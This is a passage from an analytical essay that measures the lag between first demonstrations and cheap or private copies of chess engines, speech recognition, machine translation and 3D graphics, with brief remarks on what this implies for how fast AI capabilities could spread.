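Hippke then ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first attempt used Rebel 6, from a family of programs that were among the strongest until about 2005. On a modern computer, Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish, so Hippke could not tell how much weaker it was.

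A second attempt compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 256-fold, or a doubling each year, so g in the lag formula was about 2. Hippke concluded that software accounted for 50 to 70% of the improvement in ratings, depending on which estimate of the total improvement is right.

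Hippke used only games of 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold at tournament speed. Only the newer version used a small neural network to score positions. Because Hippke ran the test only at modern strength, the 32-fold figure includes any gain from adapting to bigger computers.

The overhang has another limit. Christiano notes that modern engines contain knowledge gained on large computers, for example by playing huge numbers of games. Regan likewise says programmers now set the weights of different features through massive testing. A 486 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1994 might not have been able to develop it with the computers they had.

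Hippke ran the experiments because something similar could happen in AI. If computers that people already own are fast enough, a dangerous capability could spread as soon as someone released better software. Chess programs based on large neural networks suggest that the overhang may be smaller for modern AI. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Hippke also warns that some old machines could not run a large network at all.

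### Why chess spread so smoothly

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program on the Swedish list for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the testers introduced at about the same time as a strong new version of Rybka.

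Progress has been this steady partly because chess has an exact measure of strength. A programmer can let two versions of an engine play a thousand games overnight and keep the one that scores better. Small improvements are therefore easy to recognise, and they add up.

Programmers also needed very little from anyone else. The rules of chess are short, and no authority has to approve a new engine. IBM used a database of grandmaster games and hired grandmasters as advisers, but later programs could learn a great deal by playing against themselves. Hippke thinks even libraries of opening moves help only a little.

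Once a better program existed, copying it cost almost nothing, and programmers could study and improve open-source engines such as Stockfish. Users can also use a chess program's move immediately, without having to build anything, obtain materials or carry out an experiment.

Even so, experts disagreed widely about when computers would play at world-champion level. In 1990, Regan recounts, one group of researchers concluded that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The same year, the team that went on to build Deep Blue projected that a faster machine would reach a rating of 3,400, much higher than Deep Blue achieved. In 1999 Hsu thought that a desktop computer with a new special-purpose chip might beat the champion as early as 2000. A desktop computer did not do so until 2006, and it had no special chip. By then ordinary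 processors had become better at chess because a 64-bit processor can store the locations of all the pieces of one type as a single number, with one bit for each square of the board, and update them in a few steps.

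## Speech recognition: decades of demonstrations before it was good enough

The measured lag for speech recognition depends heavily on which test we choose. Speech recognition has many possible tests, whereas chess programmers had one famous one, beating the world champion. A machine that can pick out ten spoken digits and one that can follow two friends chatting on the phone both recognise speech.

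Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words a machine gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "send the boat to Dover" and the machine writes "send a boat to Dover", it has made one error in five words, a rate of 20%.

### Three bars and three lags

In 1952 Bell Labs built AUDREY, a machine that recognised single spoken digits. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) reported that it was right 97 to 99% of the time with one speaker, and that the circuit could be adjusted for another. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021) puts the accuracy at 90% and reports that the supporting electronics filled a rack six feet high. In 1984 the Apricot became the first personal computer to obey simple spoken commands.

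The second bar is recognizing connected speech, meaning speech without a pause after every word, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, reached it in 1976. According to *Words into action II* (Reddy, 1980), Harpy ran on a low-cost minicomputer and got 98% of words right, but only for sentences used in one task, such as asking for documents. The first well-known consumer program for connected speech, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, went on sale in June 1997.

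Microsoft reached the third milestone in 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the company's system had a word error rate of 5.8% on recorded phone calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers.

| Fixed bar | First demonstration | Later step | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from one speaker | AUDREY, 1952 | Apricot personal computer, 1984 | At most 32 years |
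| A thousand words of connected speech | Harpy, 1976 | NaturallySpeaking on a home computer, 1997 | At most 21 years |
| Phone conversation at transcribers' error rate | Microsoft, 2016 | Public weights of OpenAI's Whisper model, 2022 | About 6 years, if Whisper is good enough |

The first two lags are upper limits, because the later products exceeded the bar. NaturallySpeaking had a vocabulary of 230,000 words and accepted almost any sentence, so someone could probably have sold a program as limited as Harpy years earlier. The third lag is the least certain. Microsoft tuned its system to phone conversations, while OpenAI trained Whisper on audio of all kinds, so Whisper's release doesn't prove that the public could match Microsoft's result on those calls.

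The lags probably got shorter, because the later demonstrations needed less unusual hardware. Microsoft timed its models on a 12-core computer with a single graphics card, where each took 1 to 1.4 times the length of the speech to process it. The full system combined several models, but one alone had an error rate of 6.6%. A hobbyist with a powerful computer and the trained models could have come close to the 2016 bar straight away.

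### From stored sounds to probabilities

The earliest recognisers used template matching. The machine stored a pattern for each word, compared a new sound with every pattern and chose the closest. Later versions stretched or squeezed the sound to allow for differences in speaking speed. This worked for a few hundred words if users trained the machine on their own voice and paused after each word. In connected speech, neighbouring words change one another's sounds, so a stored pattern rarely fits.

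James and Janet Baker, who later founded Dragon Systems, replaced the patterns with a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a series of hidden states, each standing for part of a sound. Each state has a certain probability of producing what the microphone picks up in a given slice of time, and a certain probability of leading to each other state. The program learns these probabilities from recordings with transcripts. It then looks for the sequence of words W that best explains the recorded sound X, by maximising:

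P(X | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely someone is to say them. The Bakers estimated the second term from how often sequences of two or three words occur in English. This lets a program tell apart "two", "too" and "to", which sound the same.

There are far too many possible sentences for a program to check them all, so Harpy used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial guesses at each point and drops the rest. In 1987 another Carnegie Mellon program, Sphinx, combined beam search with hidden Markov models. It was trained on speech from many people, so a new user no longer had to train it.

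In the 1970s, speech recognition needed far too much computation for a product. According to MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998), a program the Bakers wrote at IBM took about an hour of mainframe time per sentence. For a four-second sentence, that is 900 times slower than real time. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 18 months, the program would take about 15 years to reach real time, and it would still need a machine as expensive as a mainframe.

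The rest had to come from better software. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which James Baker and Reddy helped write, attributes NaturallySpeaking's success to simpler algorithms that gave better performance for their cost, not to a lower error rate.

The Bakers also forecast the date well. In late 1993 they calculated from trends in speed and memory that the best desktop computers would handle connected speech within a few years. The conventional view was that a product was at least five years away and perhaps ten, and in late 1995 commentators still predicted 2000 at the earliest.

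### Nine thousand dollars to a hundred

Dragon's first general dictation program, DragonDictate, came out in 1990. Tech Monitor reported that the software and a circuit board cost $9,000, without the computer. The program recognized 30,000 words and typed 35 words a minute, but users had to pause after each word. In 1991 a rival, Kurzweil, was charging hospitals $20,000 to $30,000 for a system that included the computer. A few years later, IBM's Personal Dictation System cost $1,000 and recognized 32,000 words, according to Tech Monitor.

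By about 1996, three companies sold starter versions of dictation software for under $100, according to Speech Technology's *Speech's Price War*. The price of dictation that required pauses between words had therefore roughly halved every year, although Dragon's cheapest version recognized only 10,000 words. Faster processors had made the special circuit boards unnecessary, so companies could sell the software alone.

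For connected speech, competition brought the price down even faster. NaturallySpeaking cost $700 at its launch in June 1997. IBM released a rival program, ViaVoice, for $99 that August, and by September 1998 Dragon was charging $99.95. The cost of making the software had not fallen sevenfold in those 15 months, so a launch price can overstate the cost of a capability when only one company sells it.

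Dragon's managers predicted that within five years a computer without speech recognition would seem as primitive as one without a mouse. The Bakers had been right about the hardware, but this prediction was wrong. Most people kept typing, and Dragon and IBM together sold about 76,000 copies of their new programs in 1997.

### Why a cheap program stayed a niche product

Dictation is useful only if speaking and then correcting the text takes less time than typing it. Suppose someone speaks 100 words a minute and needs ten seconds to find and fix each error. The time for 100 words, in seconds, is then:

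60 + 10 × (number of errors)

At a word error rate of 20%, dictating 100 words takes 260 seconds, or 23 words a minute. At 5% it takes 110 seconds, or 55 words a minute. Typing the same text at 32.5 words a minute takes 185 seconds. Dictation therefore becomes faster than typing only when the error rate falls below about 12.5%, so years of progress from 40% to 20% would not have benefited this user.

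The threshold varies widely between people. With the same ten-second corrections, someone who types 60 words a minute would gain only if the error rate were below 4%, while someone whose disability limits them to 10 words a minute would gain even at 50%. This helps explain why disabled people bought the early systems. In December 1989, The Christian Science Monitor's *Voice-Recognition Systems Boom* quoted an analyst who had spoken to disabled users and thought that a system costing $10,000 to $15,000 changed the lives of those who could afford one.

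In experiments, people using dictation software spent most of their time correcting errors. In *Speech Error Correction*, Larson and Mowatt (2003) asked 12 people to dictate passages of about 90 words using three commercial programs. Dictation took 53 seconds on average and correction took 544, so the participants produced only about 10 correct words a minute. The researchers deliberately used a poorer microphone than the manufacturers recommended, which raised the number of errors. But an earlier study by Karat and colleagues, which Larson and Mowatt describe, found that people typed 32.5 correct words a minute and dictated only 13.6, or 25.1 after weeks of practice.

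Correcting errors by voice made things worse, because the program could misunderstand the correction too. In the Karat study, 32% of corrections repaired damage from an earlier correction attempt. In Larson and Mowatt's experiment, people who selected misrecognized words by voice took 1,029 seconds to correct a passage, compared with 411 seconds for people who selected them with a mouse and then repeated the intended words aloud.

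Doctors needed even better accuracy, because many already dictated to human typists and had little to correct. American Medical News (2004) reported that 95 to 98% accuracy was not enough to persuade most of them. Richard Gibson, a doctor who liked the technology, was still correcting six to eight words in every 250 and thought most colleagues would want 99% accuracy. Hospitals adopted speech recognition sooner, partly because they could pay people to check the text.

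Hospitals still needed professional transcribers many years later. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, published in 2018, examined 217 clinical notes. The software's drafts had an error rate of 7.4%, which fell to 0.4% after transcribers edited them.

The need to be reliable enough to be useful would delay some dangerous capabilities much more than others. If a program can test whether an attack on a computer has worked, the attacker loses little from failed attempts, and an unreliable model may be useful almost immediately. Mistakes that take weeks of laboratory work to discover would be a much bigger obstacle.

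### Free dictation, first on servers and then on phones

Dictation became free on phones before phones could run speech recognition themselves. In December 2009 Nuance, which had acquired Dragon's technology, released a free iPhone app that sent recordings to the company's servers, and by July 2010 it reported 3.7 million downloads. Apple's Siri assistant followed in 2011. As with free online translation, people could use the capability without having a copy of the software. Buyers of NaturallySpeaking had their own copies 12 years before Nuance's app, so speech recognition went from paid private copies to a free service and only later to free private copies.

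Servers gave providers more computing power and a continual supply of new recordings to train on. This let providers make good use of deep neural networks, which have many layers and improved accuracy considerably from about 2012. At first, a network replaced only the part of the older statistical system that estimated which sound each slice of audio contained, and the hidden Markov model still did the rest.

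Around 2014 researchers began training a single network to turn audio directly into text, which made recognisers small enough for a phone. Schalkwyk (2019), in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer*, explains that Google's server system searched a structure of almost 2 gigabytes that combined separate models of sounds, pronunciation and language. The single network was just as accurate and took up 450 megabytes, which Google cut to 80, mainly by storing each parameter less precisely. Google released it on Pixel phones in March 2019, in American English only.

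*Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on 27,500 hours of speech. Before compression, its error rate was 4.0% on dictation and 6.8% on spoken searches, compared with 5.3% and 9.3% for an older design of similar size. It ran twice as fast as real time on a Pixel phone.

The phone recogniser arrived a little over nine years after Nuance's free app. That gap overstates how long phones took to reach the quality of 2009's servers, because the 2019 phone matched the servers of 2019. He et al. note that earlier phone recognisers had already equalled servers on dictation and simple commands, and were clearly worse only on harder tasks such as spoken searches.

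By then, dictation could also be faster than typing. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) tested 48 students on an iPhone connected to a Baidu server. English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 with the touch keyboard, including corrections. The students copied short phrases in a quiet room, and two of the researchers had worked for Baidu, so the advantage was probably smaller in ordinary use, but dictation could have been much slower and still beaten typing.

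OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), was a strong general recogniser that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, about 25 times as much as Google had used for its phone network. Many of the transcripts contained mistakes, but according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), the quantity and variety of the audio made the model robust to noise, accents and different ways of speaking. Whisper often did about as well on standard tests as systems tuned for those tests.

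### Human parity depends on the humans and the microphone

Microsoft's 2016 result depended on how carefully the human transcribers worked. Xiong and colleagues sent the recordings to a commercial transcription firm as part of its normal weekly work, where one person typed each call and a second checked it. IBM let its transcribers listen more times and hear each remark in context, and they made fewer errors.

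| | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers hired by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Transcribers in IBM's study | 5.1% | 6.8% |

By IBM's standard, the 2016 system was slightly worse than people on calls between strangers and much worse on calls between friends and family. IBM's paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), describes parity on the second kind of call as "a distant dream". Almost all the training recordings were of strangers, and recognisers do worse on speech unlike their training data. Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on calls between strangers in August 2017, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). The stricter human standard therefore moves the third bar's starting date by less than a year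 for calls between strangers, and by an unknown amount for calls between friends and family.

Distance from the microphone matters even more. *NLE* (2026) presents a model with an error rate of 8.3% on meetings recorded through headsets and 21.4% on meetings recorded through a single distant microphone. At 21.4%, dictation in the example above would still be slower than typing.

In 2021, Spicer listed accents among the problems that speech recognisers still struggled with. Error rates can be much higher than average for people whose way of speaking was rare in the training audio. For them, useful speech recognition may have arrived years after the average error rate became low enough, or may not have arrived yet.

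### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Downloadable models have now caught up with commercial services on short English recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems. In March 2026 the best open model had an average word error rate of 5.42%, and the best closed one had 5.47%. Neither figure is comparable with Microsoft's 5.8%, because the leaderboard uses different recordings, many of them easier. About a third of the open systems use Whisper's design or part of its trained network.

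Closed models were still ahead on recordings longer than 30 seconds, where the best closed model had an error rate of 7.3% and the best open one 9.7%. They were also ahead across five other European languages, where the rates were 2.7% and 3.7%.

On easy speech, the leading systems have little room left to improve, so those behind them can catch up. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) presents a system with an error rate of about 1.2% on clearly read audiobooks, only 0.16 percentage points lower than its strongest competitor's.

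Public weights also let other developers adapt a model to tasks it does badly. The open model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made many errors when transcribing live speech in very short pieces. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) describes a version, released in November 2026, that transcribes 160-millisecond pieces with almost three-quarters fewer errors than the original.

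## Machine translation: a free service first, a private copy later

Most people first used machine translation through free websites. Versions that run on a user's own phone or laptop came later. Until then, only the companies running the websites could offer translation for free.

### Sixty sentences in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the demonstration used only 250 dictionary entries, six rules and just over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. The computer rented for $15,000 a month.

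Each entry was a word, a stem or an ending, with at most two English equivalents and codes for which neighbouring entries the program should check. For example, the program printed the stem "ugl-" as "angle" if the ending "-a" came next and as "coal" if the ending was "-ya". Another rule swapped two words, so that "gyeneral mayor" became "major general".

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating texts from important fields in several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he thought translating scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules.

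The demonstration was a poor basis for that forecast, because the linguists had chosen the sentences and written the dictionary to fit them. None of the sentences was a question, negative or compound, and nearly every verb was in the third person. The 20 or so sentences on subjects other than chemistry, which impressed journalists most, depended on dictionary entries and codes written just for them. Hutchins does not consider the experiment a fraud, because the program really ran and could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns.

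Ordinary text is harder because the possibilities multiply. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible combinations if each word has two translations, and almost 10 million if each has five. The clue to the right one may be several sentences away. The Georgetown team got a government grant in 1956, studied the 1954 method for a few months and dropped it. So 1954 is even less useful as a starting point for measuring a lag than 1957 is for chess, because Bernstein's chess program could play a whole game against anyone.

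### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the three US agencies that paid for most of this research asked for an independent review. The review committee, ALPAC, defined machine translation as producing useful text without human help. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that no machine had done this for general scientific text and that none was about to. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

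ALPAC printed samples from four systems translating the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The committee noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable than these, and warned that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". Hutchins thinks the comparison was unfair, because the 1954 system was a showcase for raising money and the later ones had to translate whatever text they were given.

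The raw output still had some use. In one test, people who read raw translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The government had little reason to accept this in 1966, because human translators were plentiful. About 500 were registered with the employment service in Washington as looking for work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator.

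Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years. But the report may have only sped up a decline that had already begun. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years.

### Rules, statistics and neural networks

Some work continued, and in 1970 the US Air Force began using SYSTRAN, a program built from large dictionaries and hand-written rules of grammar. Linguists needed years to add a language, and much of what they did applied to only one pair of languages. Translating among 33 languages in every direction involves 33 × 32 = 1,056 combinations.

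Around 1990, IBM researchers replaced the rules with statistics from parallel texts, which are documents that exist in two languages. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, published in English and French. The method came from speech recognition, with a French sentence F in place of the recorded sound. The program looked for the English sentence E that maximised:

P(F | E) × P(E)

The program estimated the first term from the parallel texts and the second from English text alone. Later versions matched short phrases instead of single words. Linguists no longer had to write rules for each language pair, but the method required millions of sentences that people had already translated.

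Google switched the first languages in its translation service to neural networks in late 2016. These networks convert the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, then produce the translation one piece at a time, drawing on the parts of the source that matter for each piece. Google reported that they made 60% fewer translation errors on average than its phrase-based system. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences, so the gain on ordinary documents may have been smaller. Google also needed its own special-purpose chips to run the networks fast enough for a public website.

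Today the best translators are general language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text and need far fewer parallel texts than earlier systems did. Some developers then use other models to improve them. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere did this. Its model translated a document, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, repeating the process up to ten times if necessary. Cohere then trained its model to prefer the corrected version to its own. It used human translations only in the first stage of training. A developer who wants to catch up now needs access to strong models more than a large library of translated documents.

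### Mass use came before good quality

In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a free translation website that ran on SYSTRAN, which the Air Force had used since 1970. The 27 years between Air Force use and free access for anyone with an internet connection are an upper limit on the lag for translation of 1970 quality, since SYSTRAN had improved in the meantime and people could already buy translation programs for home computers.

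Cheaper computing was only part of the change in those years. In the 1960s a keyboard operator usually had to type a printed document onto cards or tape before a machine could translate it. Text on the web was already digital, and the reader was already at a computer.

Google Translate followed in April 2006, with a statistical system. Google said in 2012 that more than 200 million people used it every month, and in 2016 that it had more than 500 million users. Both announcements came before Google switched to neural networks, so translation reached mass use while its output was still often clumsy and sometimes wrong.

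A rough translation only had to be better than no translation, whereas dictation had to beat typing. Google said in 2016 that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. At $9 per 1,000 words, the lowest price ALPAC found for government translation, that would have cost more than $900 million a day. Almost nobody would have paid that, so most of this use must have been new rather than work taken from translators. People wanted the gist of a web page or a message, and they could get it for free.

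### From Google's servers to the phone

Google added offline translation to its Android app in March 2013, almost seven years after it launched its translation website. The offline version used the statistical method. Neural translation moved from online to offline use much faster.

| Step in neural translation | Date | Time after the free service |
|---|---|---|
| Free service: Google Translate's first group of languages | November 2016 | – |
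| Offline packs in Google's phone app | June 2018 | 19 months |
| Meta's public model for 200 languages, NLLB-200 | July 2022 | 5 years 8 months |
| Translation built into the Firefox browser | September 2023 | 6 years 10 months |

The 2018 packs covered 59 languages and took up 35 to 45 megabytes each. Their translations were probably somewhat worse than those from Google's servers, so the lag at strictly equal quality may be a little longer than 19 months. The packs were also less than a full private copy, because Google decided who could download them and did not let anyone modify them, though it could not see what people translated offline. Anyone may copy and modify Meta's and Firefox's models, although Meta's licence forbids commercial use. Researchers had published neural models for some languages well before 2022, so the date in the table is late for a language such as French.

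Developers made the models smaller and faster in several ways. The most important was distillation, in which a small model learns from millions of sentences that a large one has translated. This works better than training the small model on human translations, because people translate the same sentence in many ways, and the large model's more consistent translations are easier to imitate. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 then cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The model also runs faster if it chooses only from words that are likely to appear in the translation of a given sentence. With methods like these, a European research project that included Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, got neural translation to run on an ordinary laptop processor.

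Shrinking a model works less well when it goes too far. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to compress general language models for translation. One model in the competition, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, takes up 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which requires a specialist's computer, and 6 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop.

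The 19-month gap is how long the engineering took when Google wanted to put translation on phones. Travellers often lack a data connection, and Google had no reason to fear private copies of a translation tool. A company that wanted to keep a capability on its own servers would not have released it so soon. Users would have to wait for somebody else to release it, which may take closer to the six to seven years that passed before Meta and Mozilla acted.

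### Did machines match people in 2018?

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored its sentences about as highly as those of professional translators, but the raters saw each sentence on its own.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference between machine and human translations for accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. A machine that translates one sentence at a time may give the same company two different names in one article, which a judge can't notice from a single sentence.

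A second group, led by Antonio Toral, found that half the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators were better.

The organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, have since fixed both problems. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used documents originally written in the source language and picked difficult ones. For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

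Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs in which they were included. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. From English into Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translator, and the best scored 88.4 to the human's 82.1. From Japanese into Chinese, the human translator scored higher than every system.

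These human translations were professional work, but they did not get the checking that a contract or a published novel would, and that seems to matter a great deal. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 among the 2026 entries. Translations that a person produced by revising a draft averaged 1.3, the best of all. An automatic judge may simply score polished text higher, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which used human evaluation, also found that machines now surpass the human reference in accuracy. For widely used languages, the 2018 claim was premature by several years at most.

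### Small open models in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 a downloadable model could compete with well-known online services. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues scored translations of the 2026 WMT texts. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, got 79.5 points, compared with 68.2 for Google Translate and 81.4 for DeepL, a commercial service. On an older set of texts, scored differently, Google Translate was slightly ahead of Gemma, 80.8 to 79.2. At 4 bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B would take up about 16 gigabytes, so it needs a powerful home computer.

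Much smaller models translate almost as well. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, presents a translation model with 1.8 billion parameters, which would fit into about a gigabyte. The model averaged 75.1 points, compared with 71.1 for Microsoft Translator. Its lead came from the WMT texts and from minority languages of China. Microsoft Translator scored a point higher on translation between English and 31 other widely used languages.

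AI judges produced all these 2026 scores, and a developer can train a model to score well with such judges. In 2025 an earlier Tencent system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. A free private copy is probably now about as good as an established free service but still worse than the best language models.

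### Icelandic is years behind Ukrainian

An average lag can hide large differences between languages. The WMT judges gave these scores in 2025 for translation from English:

| Translator | Into Ukrainian | Into Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 90.3 | 77.6 |
| TowerPlus-9B (open-weight) | 84.2 | 57.4 |

Different people judged each language, so a machine's score is best compared with the human score in the same column. TowerPlus-9B, which can run on a good laptop, was 3 points behind the human in Ukrainian and 30 behind in Icelandic. Meta's 2022 model scored only 24.1 in Icelandic, even though Icelandic is one of its 200 languages. A company can therefore announce support for a language years before the translations are of much use. Online services had the same problem. One that the organisers did not name scored 51.8, less than TowerPlus-9B.

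The number of speakers does not explain these gaps by itself. Bhojpuri, an Indian language, has far less text online than its tens of millions of speakers would suggest. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 in it, ahead of the human translator's 92.6, and Meta's model scored 75.6. Bhojpuri's closeness to Hindi may have helped. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, even the human translation scored only 9.6 and the judges rarely agreed with one another, so these results do not show how well the machines translate it.

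Translation quality for a language can catch up quickly once a developer decides to include that language. Tencent's previous 1.8-billion-parameter model, also from 2026, covered 38 languages. It scored 24.4 for translation between Chinese and 64 less common languages outside that set. Its successor, which is no larger but was trained on 102 languages, scored 73.5.

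## Real-time graphics: special chips and a mass market

Chess engines, dictation and translation spread mostly on processors that people already owned for other reasons. 3D graphics needed special chips, which companies could afford to design because millions of people wanted to play games. The lag was about six years for the textured scenes of early 3D games. For ray tracing, which computes realistic reflections and shadows, it was 38 years from the first well-known images, but probably under a year or two from the first real-time demonstration of a film-quality scene.

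### How a computer draws a 3D scene

In real-time graphics, the computer draws each picture while the user is watching, usually 30 or 60 times a second. Most games do this by rasterisation:

1. The program stores every object as a mesh of triangles, with three coordinates for each corner.
2. It calculates where each corner appears from the viewer's position, and how much light falls on it.
3. It works out which pixels each triangle covers.
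4. For each of those pixels, it compares the triangle's distance with the nearest distance found so far, which it keeps in a table called the z-buffer. If the triangle is farther away, something hides it, and the program leaves the pixel alone.
5. Otherwise it colours the pixel using a texture, which is a flat image, such as a picture of bricks, wrapped around the object.

A chip can process many triangles and pixels at once because each can be handled with little information about the others. The z-buffer is simple but uses a lot of memory. Haines recalls in *Ray and Path Tracing Today* that Ivan Sutherland and two other graphics researchers called it "ridiculously expensive" in 1974. By 1996 it was a standard feature of a $300 graphics card.

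### From a NASA simulator to a $300 card

In August 1964 NASA installed a General Electric machine that drew a textured ground surface 30 times a second, according to Christianson's *History of Visual Systems in the Systems Engineering Simulator*. Earlier spaceflight simulators had moved a television camera over a large scale model. In 1968 NASA added solid objects such as lunar mountains, but a scene could have only 240 edges, and each edge needed its own circuit board.

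Two decades later, many flight simulators still cost millions of dollars. *Flight Simulators for Under $100,000* (Zyda, McGhee and colleagues, 1988) described one that ran on a Silicon Graphics (SGI) workstation with a list price under $75,000. Three students on a beginners' graphics course wrote the software in less than six person-weeks. The simulator drew only three or four frames a second, and the z-buffer was too slow to use.

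SGI's RealityEngine makes a good fixed bar, because Akeley (1993), in *RealityEngine graphics*, published its measured speed. The table compares it with later systems.

| System | Approximate price | Textured pixels per second | Triangles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGI RealityEngine, 1993 | $170,000 | Over 240 million | Over 1 million |
| SGI InfiniteReality, 1996 | Over $100,000 | 710 million | Over 7 million |
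| 3Dfx Voodoo, 1996 | $300, plus a PC | 45 million | 350,000 |
| Nvidia GeForce 256, 1999 | A few hundred dollars, plus a PC | 480 million (rated) | At least 10 million (rated) |

Tech Monitor gives $170,000 as the price of the cheapest system that at first included RealityEngine2, a later version of RealityEngine. *InfiniteReality*, by Montrym, Baum and colleagues, gives the InfiniteReality speeds, and *3Dfx Interactive's Voodoo Graphics Specs* gives the Voodoo's.

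In May 1996 SGI cut the price of one RealityEngine2 machine from $109,900 to $59,900. A marketing manager said this brought the technology within reach of "the mass markets" (Nextgov, *SGI slashes prices, targets wider market*, 1996). Six months later the Voodoo chips came out on cards that cost about $300 (Peddie, *Famous Graphics Chips 3Dfx's Voodoo*).

The Voodoo had less than a fifth of the RealityEngine's pixel speed, so it did not reach the bar, but games needed less than that. Air Force Magazine (1989) put the requirement for a military simulator at a million pixels 60 times a second, or 60 million pixels a second. A game with 640 × 480 pixels needs about 18 million at the same frame rate. The Voodoo could therefore draw each pixel more than twice per frame, which was useful because surfaces overlap.

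The GeForce 256 exceeded the RealityEngine's performance in late 1999, at least by Nvidia's figures. Those figures were theoretical peaks and, unlike Akeley's, did not include the smoothing of jagged edges. The lag was therefore about six years, or slightly more. If the PC cost $2,000, the total price fell about 74-fold, halving roughly every year. The true fall was probably a little smaller, because SGI often sold below list price.

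### Why SGI did not make the cheap card

In 1990 SGI tried to sell its technology to PC owners as a graphics card priced at just under $5,000, but almost nobody bought it. Its chief executive, Ed McCracken, explained why SGI gave up: "This is a low-margin business, and we're a high-margin company" (Maher 2023, *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 2*).

Some employees then left to sell the same card through a new company, Pellucid, for as little as $1,000. They sold no more than 2,000 cards. Few people would buy the card without games that used it, and game developers saw no reason to support a card that few people owned.

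Three of the people behind Pellucid founded 3Dfx in 1994. Their investor, Gordon Campbell, insisted that the next card cost at most a third as much, so they left a lot out of it. The card, called the Voodoo, stored only 16 bits of colour per pixel and drew only triangles. It could not display an ordinary Windows desktop, so buyers had to keep their old graphics card and connect the two with a cable. The engineers also left step 2 of rasterisation to the PC's main processor, because Intel's new Pentium was fast enough.

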